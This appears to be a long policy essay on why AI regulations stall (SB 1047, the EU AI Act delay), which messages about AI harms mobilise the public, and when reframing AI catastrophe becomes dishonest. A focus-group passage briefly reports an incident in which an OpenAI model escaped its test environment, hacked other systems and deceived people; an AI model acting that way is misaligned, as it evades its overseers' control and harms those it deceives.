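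Pollsters got very different results depending on how they described SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce told voters that the bill would make "small startup companies" risk tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found 28% in favour and 46% against. The American Prospect pointed out that no startup would face the rules unless it spent over $100 million training a model. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the safety tests instead and found 59% to 70% in favour. Its *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* found that 52% wanted Newsom to sign the bill and 14% wanted a veto.

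A public backlash probably does not explain the veto, since even the Chamber's loaded question did not produce a majority against the bill. The organised opposition came mainly from companies. According to Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups representing Google and Meta all lobbied against the bill. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including three who represented parts of Silicon Valley, also asked for a veto.

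Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave other reasons for his veto. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than their use in risky settings, and said that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

The lobbying does not prove that Newsom was insincere. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, and the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) notes that he also signed limits on "addictive" social media feeds that technology trade groups opposed. But the same article lists large campaign donations from technology executives. It also quotes him as saying that his view of SB 1047 depended on "who the last person on the call was", and companies had the money to lobby him often.

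A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its passage fits the idea that disclosure rules are easier to enact than liability rules, although the politics of AI had also changed by then.

### Why Europe postponed its rules

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire. Companies were supposed to comply from August 2026. A deal described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* delays some of these duties until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

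The official reason was that the EU was not ready. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the technical standards companies needed were late and that some countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules.

Industry had also campaigned for a delay. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) says the trade association had led calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposal with what companies had asked for. DIGITALEUROPE and another trade group wanted a delay of at least 12 months after the standards came out, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. By Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's count, the digital industry's annual spending on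 EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and similar wording is not proof of why officials agreed. Companies and officials may have wanted a delay for the same practical reason, but there is little sign that voters wanted one. When the European Commission asked for comments, several business representatives called for a new timetable, while the citizens and campaign groups who addressed this opposed it. People who answer consultations are not typical voters, but they are the only members of the public known to have influenced the debate directly.

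Neither case was a backlash like Ontario's, because neither set of rules had taken effect and voters could not have been reacting to their costs. The high-risk duties also have little to do with AI takeover. But the cases do suggest that general public support is a weak defence against companies with a specific complaint, especially when the complaint is partly right. European officials could have removed the best argument for delay by finishing the standards on time.

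### Laws written after a disaster

Governments that wait for the public to prioritise a risk may act only after a disaster. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at the same time. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found that such events do not change policy by themselves. The US Congress discussed prevention more after earthquakes than after hurricanes, partly because scientists and engineers concerned with earthquakes had already organised to press for it.

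Having a proposal ready can help a law pass quickly once the public becomes concerned. When the public learned in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data, campaigners in California had already prepared a strict privacy measure for a public vote. To keep it off the ballot, legislators passed a milder law in about a week. Voters strengthened that law two years later, and about 20 other states have since passed privacy laws.

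Speed can also produce bad laws. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, giving the government wide surveillance powers that Americans argued about for years. A government frightened by an AI disaster might adopt permanent emergency powers, or ban whichever technology was in the news. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, it might restrict hacking tools and do nothing about the risk that AI systems escape human control.

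The thermostatic model also suggests that regulation passed quickly after a disaster can provoke a backlash. Suppose a disaster raises the public's preferred level of regulation from 60 to 90, and the government quickly moves from 20 to 85. If fear fades and the preferred level returns to 60, demand for more regulation becomes −25 (60 minus 85). People will then want to undo much of the law, including parts that were worth keeping. If one party passed the law alone, the other has an easy issue to campaign on.

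Attention can also fade before it leads to lasting change. Covid-19 killed millions of people and led to an international pandemic agreement, but much of the political will and money for preparation disappeared as life returned to normal. Waiting for a disaster to focus attention is reasonable only if the first one is small enough to learn from.

### What to do first

The evidence favours starting with preparation, disclosure and testing. These measures impose costs mainly on a few companies, and later measures depend on them. A government cannot enforce a limit on computing power without inspectors, or fail a dangerous system without an agreed test. Test results could also give people a concrete reason to support stricter rules, unlike a specialist's probability estimate.

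Measures with broad costs should come later, but officials can draft them now. They could write a law for a temporary halt, say which test results would trigger it, and set a date on which it expires unless the legislature renews it. They could also decide in advance how to compensate people who lose work. The experience of Ontario and France suggests doing this before the costs begin, since it is hard to persuade people that a policy is fair once they are angry about it. Officials would have to consult people outside the AI industry, such as hospital staff and small firms that rely on AI.

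One serious drawback of this order is that it may be too slow. Christiano expects much of the danger within three years, which leaves no time to introduce one measure, wait for the public to get used to it and then try the next. A specialist who shares his estimate could still accept the order but would want all the measures drafted at once, with triggers that depend on what AI systems can do rather than on set dates.

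The other is that modest laws might weaken demand for stronger ones. If voters hear that the government has "dealt with AI" by making companies publish safety plans, they may stop asking for more while the danger keeps growing. Officials can reduce this risk by saying what a disclosure law does not do, and by having regulators report each year on which dangers remain. But politicians seldom advertise the limits of their own laws, so independent testers would probably have to do it.

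## Do messages about familiar harms move people more than warnings of extinction?

Advocates who want stricter AI rules than voters currently demand can warn that AI might end humanity, or they can start with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. Messages about these familiar harms do better in most tests. But the tests usually measure what people say or do within minutes of reading a message, and none tracks participants until a law passes.

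### Picking the best and worst of four

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI.

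The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. They did this 15 times. People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks, and having to choose prevents that.

A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so one with 1,050 "best" choices and 700 "worst" choices would score +0.1. Messages about jobs had the highest average score of the six themes, and those about children also scored well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. Existential risk came last overall,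 and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Every question produces one best and one worst message, so some messages must score below zero. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages still has to pick a worst one from each set of four. The result therefore shows that the extinction messages did worse than the others, but not that they had no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond this result when they conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

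Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real, greatly lowered the mental health average, which was about zero without it. A different extinction message might also have done better, although the researchers found that the theme generally mattered more than how they presented it.

The message about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which suggests that people don't reject every message about catastrophe. An advocate who worries about AI-designed pandemics could use that message.

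Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction did badly: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. The 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After* seems to count against the first explanation, because it raised concern about a threat to almost everyone. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, the main obstacle is that people have nothing to compare an AI takeover with, and a serious AI accident could change that.

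### From approval to action

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026 and registered its plan in advance. The researchers measured how willing participants were to act after reading about AI harms. The table compares the two studies.

| Harm | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States | Social Change Lab's mobilisation index, Britain |
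|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | Not tested | 100 |
| Lost jobs | First of six themes | 58 |
| Damage to children or relationships | Second (children) | 38 (relationships) |
| Human extinction | Last | 14 |

Extinction came last in both studies, but a different harm came first in each. The harm that did best in Britain was not among the American messages, and jobs did much less well in Britain than the American result would suggest. Focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues may help explain the result for jobs. Participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

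A data centre, by contrast, needs permission from someone residents can lobby. Pownall's petition to the British Parliament about environmental effects, *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, gained 28,882 signatures within six weeks of its publication in October 2026.

The index scores are relative to the other harms, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on a warning of extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But signing takes only a moment, and the petition was for regulation in general, so we can't tell from the signatures whether people still cared a month later or wanted rules against AI takeover. In a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab listed the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting will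 not mobilise people outside it.

A message can also change minds without producing action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic. In the second experiment, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points.

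The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but ranked last of eight strategies for gaining signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The comparison covered only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the message people call most compelling is the one that will get them to act.

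They also found that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Large majorities already favour AI rules, so a campaign that wants signatures may gain more by asking these supporters to do something specific than by looking for a better theme. One of the eight petitions concerned nuclear disarmament, and the effects were fairly consistent across all eight, so a frightening subject does not seem to stop people from acting.

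Most of the people who test messages about AI are also campaigners or advise them. Trippenbach and colleagues write that the public must demand action on AI. Social Change Lab promised to advise at least two AI advocacy organisations, and its essay in Waging Nonviolence (2025) called for "credible, passionate people" to explain AI threats and move others to act. Both groups therefore have a reason to find that mobilisation works and that their research can improve it. They have less reason to want extinction messages to rank last, since Trippenbach and colleagues say warnings of mortal danger were what moved them themselves. A replication by researchers who don't advise campaigns would still be useful.

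### Do extinction stories distract from other harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, others about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

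The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The difference did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

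This is good evidence that an individual can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about institutions, where one subject can take up time or money that another needs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI as human, makes this point about funding and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose between chatbots and AI takeover, even if every member worries about both.

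Whatever they had read, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones but rated the two as roughly equal in impact. The impact ratings were probably similar because a scale that stops at ten leaves no room for the difference between biased hiring software and human extinction, or because people did not picture extinction at all. Reading five headlines can make people think AI is somewhat more capable of ending humanity without giving them any idea of what that would involve.

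### Stories about the reader's own life

If distance is the problem, a vivid story might reduce it. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that asks people about their lives and then writes the opening of a story in which a policy disaster happens to them. Participants continue the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggests phrases. In one experiment, they wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding, and in the other, about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day.

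Two experiments compared people who had co-written a story about a danger with people who had read an expert's story on the same issue. In both, the average co-writer felt closer to the danger than about 64% of the readers did. Neither topic was AI risk, but both involve dangers that people seldom connect with themselves.

Support for policy did not rise as reliably. The average co-writer was more supportive than about 71% of the readers on satellites, but only 56% on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference was smaller on science funding because people already had firmer views on it. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage and divided people more by ideology. Many people's opinions about AI takeover are probably still as unsettled as opinions about satellite security. If so, personal stories could change them, but this may become harder as the parties take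 sides.

Extinction is harder to turn into such a story because people cannot imagine their own lives after it, as they can imagine a week without card payments. Advocates would have to write about an earlier stage, perhaps a day when AI systems have taken over a hospital's computers and staff cannot switch them off. One participant found even the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they thought little about policy. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the writing, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

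### The case for direct warnings

The best-known success of direct warnings involved legislators. ControlAI, a British campaign group that had only three full-time staff, briefed members of the UK Parliament about extinction and loss of control, and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to publicly back AI safety measures.

This suggests that an audience with time to listen and ask questions does not need to hear about jobs first. The evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because the members who agreed to a meeting may already have been sympathetic, and nobody briefed a similar group about familiar harms for comparison. Publicly supporting a measure is also less politically risky than voting against the party leadership. Still, a message that came last in surveys won commitments from lawmakers.

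ControlAI has also taken its warning to the public on YouTube. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the group's own channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. The messenger affects how many people hear a warning, though a view does not show that the viewer believed it.

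Canvassers report something similar. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, an account by a volunteer who campaigned for candidates such as Alex Bores, says that voters became much more willing to discuss existential risk over about six months. Other volunteers had similar conversations. The author used "open" to mean that voters accepted statements such as "we could lose control over it", not that they agreed on a probability of extinction. Some voters may have been thinking of losing control to large companies rather than to machines.

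*101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, based on door-to-door canvassing in New York and New Jersey, concluded that AI risk mattered to voters and that candidates of both parties could gain by promising to regulate it. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 101 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The author, who had never canvassed before, named several sources of bias, including which people agree to talk to a stranger at the door.

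Audiences that choose to hear a direct warning respond well to it. Kestin and Soares report that after the Harvard event, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 70%, though most attendees were already worried when they arrived.

Public opinion has also changed since the early message tests. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing, and put concern about loss of control at around 60%. By September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. The questions differ, so the size of any rise is uncertain. Prominent warnings, such as Bernie Sanders's talk of a 10% or 20% chance of extinction, may have contributed, but so may events such as the hacking of Hugging Face in July. A ranking of messages from 2025 may already be out of date.

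### Will support for one cause carry over to another?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to go beyond jobs and children. They hope public anger about a chatbot linked to a suicide, for example, will lead to safety tests, independent audits and whistleblower protections, which could later help prevent catastrophe. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together as "the environment". But they call this spillover "not guaranteed" and warn that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

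None of these experiments measured how many of the people recruited by each message went on to support a particular policy, such as a limit on computing power, so they cannot show which message does more to prevent AI catastrophe. Suppose a message about jobs recruits 300 of every 1,000 people who hear it, and 20% of those recruits go on to support the limit. That gives 60 supporters. If a warning of extinction recruits only 100 of every 1,000, but 70% of them support the limit, it gives 70.

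*One year of PauseAI UK* describes a march of around 300 people as the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on AI risks. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and the two groups brought similar numbers of marchers. This shows that people with different worries can march together, but far fewer people marched than signed the petition about data centres, which drew tens of thousands of signatures, even allowing for how much easier it is to sign.

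Others think a broad coalition would do harm. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the researcher Anton Leicht, who expects such a movement to confuse the debate with misguided proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, said the two sides disagree even about the facts of data centres' water use. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that climate groups can disagree about tactics because they share the goal of limiting warming. Groups worried about AI have no such common goal.

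A campaign can also use both kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. One argument worked with conservative and liberal men and women alike. It began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and deceived people, and only then turned to future catastrophe. The incident gives listeners the point of comparison that Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction lacked. Focus groups are too small to show how the country would respond, but a larger experiment could easily compare this order with a direct warning.

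### Matching the message to the audience

The most suitable message depends on who is listening and what the advocate wants them to do.

| Audience | Aim | Best-supported approach | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general public | Get them to act on AI at all | Present harms that people can picture and influence | Whether the effect lasts or carries over to catastrophe |
| People who have not heard the case for AI takeover | Show them that the danger is plausible | A direct explanation, perhaps after a recent incident | Whether belief changes how they vote |
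| People who already want AI rules | Get them to act on that belief | A specific request, with less concern for the theme | Whether they will do more than sign |
| Legislators and their staff | Win a public commitment or a law | Direct briefings with time for questions | How the same people would respond to other messages |

The choice of message also depends on the policy. Independent safety tests can address both familiar harms and the risk of extinction, so a campaign for them can honestly begin with chatbots that harm children. It is much harder to justify a long halt to AI development by pointing to those chatbots, since better age checks would protect children at far lower cost. Anyone who asks voters for a halt will eventually have to explain why they think AI could escape human control, even if that message gets fewer signatures.

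## When does reframing AI catastrophe become dishonest?

Reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to a concern the audience already has instead of the one that motivates the advocate. A campaigner who fears an AI takeover may talk to parents about chatbots, because messages about children do better than warnings of extinction in most tests. Even if everything the campaigner says is true, the parents may come away with a false idea of what the campaign is for.

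On a simple account of deception, people lie when they say something they believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. They mislead when they use true statements or silence to leave someone with a false belief. The table applies this account to five things advocates do.

| Practice | Example | Does it deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which true concern to mention first | "Chatbots have hurt children. I also fear that we could lose control of AI." | No |
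| Building a coalition of people with different reasons | "Some of us fear for our jobs and others for humanity's survival. We all want AI tested." | No |
| Leaving out one's main reason | "I'm here because chatbots have hurt children," from someone who is there mainly because of extinction | Often, by misleading |
| Exaggerating a lesser harm | "AI is draining the country's water," from someone who knows the national figures | Yes, by lying |
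| Denying the main reason when asked | "No, this has nothing to do with extinction." | Yes, by lying |

An advocate can also exaggerate with a true number. Someone who knows how little water US data centres consume per person, but quotes the total in billions of gallons to cause alarm, is misleading people.

Leaving out the main reason is the hardest practice to judge, because nobody can say everything. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out that people always select which truths to tell, often the ones that make them look good, so avoiding false statements doesn't make a person honest. But selecting isn't always deceptive, since readers don't expect a leaflet about chatbots to list all its writer's worries. The omission misleads when readers would naturally take the stated reason for the main one, and when the difference affects what they are agreeing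 to. The organiser's motive doesn't change what a parent asks for by signing a petition for age checks, but it matters to a parent who joins the group and gives it money, because that parent is also supporting whatever the group does next.

### Is silence a lie?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who helped found the AI company Conjecture, took a strict view in their 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people who privately wanted to stop progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what a human mind can) but thought a stop was infeasible. These people publicly backed something milder and kept quiet about wanting a stop to avoid seeming extreme. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably leads others to believe false things.

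Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safety measures as their systems become more capable. Some specialists endorsed these policies much more loudly than they said that development should stop, so people told Leahy and Alfour that most of the field disagreed with them about stopping.

A commenter replied that hiding a belief is misleading but isn't what people normally call a lie, and that backing a second-best policy need not be dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference for $20. Similarly, a specialist who wants a halt can honestly campaign for safety tests, provided they admit to wanting a halt if asked.

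Alfour's follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, defines lying as communicating anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. Under this definition a person can lie by accident, which stretches the word too far, since calling someone a liar normally accuses them of intent. But the definition does capture what matters to listeners, who end up with the same false belief whether or not the speaker meant to mislead them. An advocate who chooses true statements to create a false impression deserves little credit for their accuracy.

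Alfour accepts that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer at the door who asks where your friend is. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might think a little concealment is similarly justified if it could save billions of lives. But the lie at the door deceives the attacker, whereas a campaign that hides its motive deceives the people it wants to protect, who also have to decide what to do about the danger.

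In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of MIRI argues mainly that candour works. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

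Soares also thinks timidity hurt SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Safety reports were a strangely small thing to ask for if the bill's supporters believed everyone might die, and he suspects this made the bill look "fishy". National politicians talked about AI rules as if the aim were to protect established companies from competition. A friend of his who had helped write the bill thought instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits the veto fits both views. The narrower SB 53 became law later that year, which fits his friend's view somewhat better.

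Soares's newer evidence came from asking people to endorse his book about extinction. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and praising a book doesn't commit anyone to voting for a law. Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what one believes, not sounding certain or aggressive, so an advocate can follow his advice while admitting doubt about the probability.

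### The case for familiar themes

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for starting from ordinary people's concerns. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told the magazine that extinction was his main concern, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that protests over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres were about symptoms, and that the disease was a set of unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power.

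People who take this position point out that the familiar harms are real, and that political coalitions always include people with different motives. A law requiring companies to meet a list of safety conditions before releasing a system could win support from artists worried about copyright, parents worried about chatbots and specialists worried about AI takeover. None of them would have to pretend to share the others' reasons. Sherman hid nothing in the interview with Transformer, but a parent who sees only a leaflet about children will not have read it.

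McCoy's diagnosis is only partly right. A reader of the Transformer essay objected that loss of control, in which an AI acts against its overseers, isn't an extension of job loss. A publicly owned laboratory that was fully accountable to voters could still build a system it couldn't control. An advocate therefore claims too much by telling a worker displaced by AI that it is "all the same problem", even if both problems get worse when companies race.

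In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction, but he respects their honesty. Citing a large British study, probably Social Change Lab's trial, he predicts a flood of environmental arguments from people who used to talk about extinction.

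Testing messages becomes dishonest when the results decide what a group claims to believe. A doctor who finds out which explanation persuades smokers to quit is not deceiving them. But if an organisation thinks data centres do little environmental harm and campaigns on that harm because that message tested best, Ng's criticism is right. He also warns that exaggerated fears can do lasting damage, and blames oil companies for spreading fear of nuclear power that kept dirtier energy in use. His standard applies to AI's defenders too, including the California Chamber of Commerce, whose poll misleadingly described SB 1047 as a threat to small startups.

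One PauseAI organiser initially expected that people who joined for any reason would later accept the extinction argument, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organiser got PauseAI's material shared in "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group of 80,000 people, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. After about a year of reconsidering, the organiser concluded that PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does.

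PauseAI still uses current events. When it accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, it used signs, speeches and a comic sketch to explain that the broken promises mattered because of the risk of extinction. This is a good example of starting with a recent grievance without hiding the main reason. The organiser's failures are weak evidence about recruitment in general, though, because artists may have ignored PauseAI for many reasons, and opposition to data centres has since drawn far larger crowds.

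### What concealment costs

A law aimed at the stated harm may do nothing about catastrophe. Leicht notes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that many policies satisfy people who want AI regulation without making AI safer. Tests before release can serve both aims, but someone still has to ask for them to cover loss of control, and a group that has never mentioned that risk will find the request hard to explain.

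Allies may also leave once they achieve their own goal, and some will never have shared the larger one. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) calls opposition to data centres "just a starting point", but the next steps it recommends include taxing AI and building publicly controlled AI, which fall far short of stopping AI development. Other allies go further than their original cause. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that fights data centres, published *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), which calls AI a threat to the economy and democracy as well as the planet. One group's change of position can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that allies can take on a larger aim when somebody argues for it openly, which a group that conceals the aim cannot do.

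Exposure is a more serious risk. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks public opposition to the ban carried weight because politicians believed it was genuine, and that the ban's supporters could have dismissed it if safety groups had visibly organised it. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, has since accused Humans First of being a fake grassroots movement. The accusation shows that opponents will look for evidence of astroturfing, but not that the group deceived anyone or lost any trust.

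Concealing a campaign's motive can fail even as a tactic, because the motive may be exposed. Suppose an open campaign has a 30% chance of success, and hiding the motive raises that to 40% if nobody finds out but lowers it to 10% if somebody does. Concealment then makes success less likely whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. Journalists already trace the funding of AI groups, so the chance may be that high. Exposure may also make the public trust other specialists less, which this calculation leaves out. Opponents will accuse open groups of bad faith too, but an open group can point to what it said from the beginning.

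Leicht's own alternative risks being dishonest. He favours narrow organisations, such as groups for artists or young people, that outsiders can't identify as mainly concerned with AI safety, and says they would provide "cloud cover". A youth group that campaigns on child safety because its members care about it deceives no one, but if a funder created the group to provide cover for another goal, its members would be among the people misled.

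Concealment also deprives the public of a chance to change its ranking. Many people rank AI catastrophe low because they have hardly considered it, and specialists who keep the argument from voters can't then cite voters' ignorance as a reason to overrule them. A single campaign leaflet that omits extinction withholds very little, since plenty of people now warn about it openly and most Americans are already concerned. Silence from respected specialists does more harm because it makes those who speak up look like a fringe, as Leahy and Alfour complained.

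### A campaign against data centres

Suppose a group mainly wants to slow the development of the most capable AI systems because its leaders fear an AI takeover. It campaigns for a state moratorium on new data centres, but its leaflets mention only water and electricity bills.

The temptation to reframe AI catastrophe is easy to understand. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* observes that AI safety advocates are few and need allies, and that local opposition to data centres has been much easier to organise. Spotlight PA (2026) counted more than 800 groups in 49 states fighting some 1,500 planned sites. Krueger's *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) reports that 40 of 41 data centre ballot measures went against the industry in the November elections.

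The hypothetical group's motive matters most when a company offers a deal. If the company promised to pay for all the grid upgrades and to cool its computers with recycled water, many residents would accept because their complaint would be settled, but the group's leaders would refuse because the data centre would still run AI. If the leaders had hidden their aim, they would have to invent new objections about water or use residents' trust to block an agreement that residents want.

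The moratorium might not serve the hidden aim. Andy Masley, a blogger, is very worried about advanced AI but has spent much of his time correcting claims about data centres. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centres in one state would slow AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, assuming companies build none of the blocked centres elsewhere. Ten such bans would add up to about four days at most. Masley says companies train frontier systems at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no local ban that has stopped one. He also worries that a politician who backs a moratorium will get credit for being tough on AI and feel no need to regulate the systems themselves.

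Masley allows that a national moratorium with strict export controls could be different. Bernie Sanders proposed something close to this in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which states its purposes unusually openly. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It also states that the moratorium would last until Congress passes laws that provide for government review of AI products before release, protect workers, keep data centres from raising utility bills or harming the environment, and let affected communities reject them.

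The bill also shows that a broad coalition can support measures aimed at catastrophe. One claim in the debate around *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* was that a moratorium not designed around extinction would lack export controls and limits on companies' internal use of AI. Sanders's bill has export controls, but the review it requires applies to products before release, so a company could still use a dangerous system internally. It could also keep training systems in its existing data centres.

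Disclosing a reason in a bill doesn't guarantee that voters hear it. When Sen. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill, she spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society", according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But the Associated Press story on PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), opened with safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Campaigners therefore need to state their main reason more than once, where supporters will see it. Sanders had done this a month earlier in his office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, where he agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity and then said these were not the only concerns.

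The group in the example could make its campaign honest with a few sentences on the leaflet:

"We want to slow down the most advanced AI because we think it could cause a catastrophe. We also think this data centre could raise your electricity bills. We would still oppose the data centre even if the company covered those costs. Blocking data centres in this state would do little on its own to slow AI."

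Residents can learn from the third sentence where their interests may differ from the group's. The group will lose some support by including the fourth, but residents need that information if they are giving up jobs or tax revenue partly to make AI safer. The group should also name its main funders and let residents decide whether to accept a deal. If its leaders don't believe the claim about bills, they should say "many residents worry about their bills" instead of "we think".

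This much openness probably wouldn't shock anyone. Spotlight PA found that people already join the same local fight because of light pollution, greenhouse gases or existential fears about AI. David Krueger, who founded a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, makes his own motive clear when he writes that a data-centre moratorium "isn't enough" and that he wants to stop the production of chips that can train AI. He describes other people's motives less carefully, saying the vote was about pausing AI itself. Many Americans support a pause, but few opponents of data centres mentioned AI when Gallup asked for their reasons.

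The group also has to decide how to handle its allies' false claims. Masley refuses to go along with such claims, and says that as far as he knows no AI safety group spreads them. He argues that people who already make startling claims about the future can't risk being caught bending simple facts about water. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* warns against meeting people's worries about data centres with "well actually", because people hate being told what to think. The essay has a point about manners, and campaigners needn't correct every neighbour at a public meeting. But they shouldn't print a false figure, applaud it from the stage or base a petition on it.

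### Tests for an advocate

Advocates who are unsure about a message can ask themselves a few questions:

- Would supporters object on learning the full motive, because it would have changed their decision?
- If the harm in the message disappeared tomorrow, would the campaign continue, and do supporters know that?
- Could the advocate give the same speech with all their different audiences in one room?
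- Would they accept the evidence for this claim if it helped their opponents?
- If a journalist asked for their main reason, would they give it?

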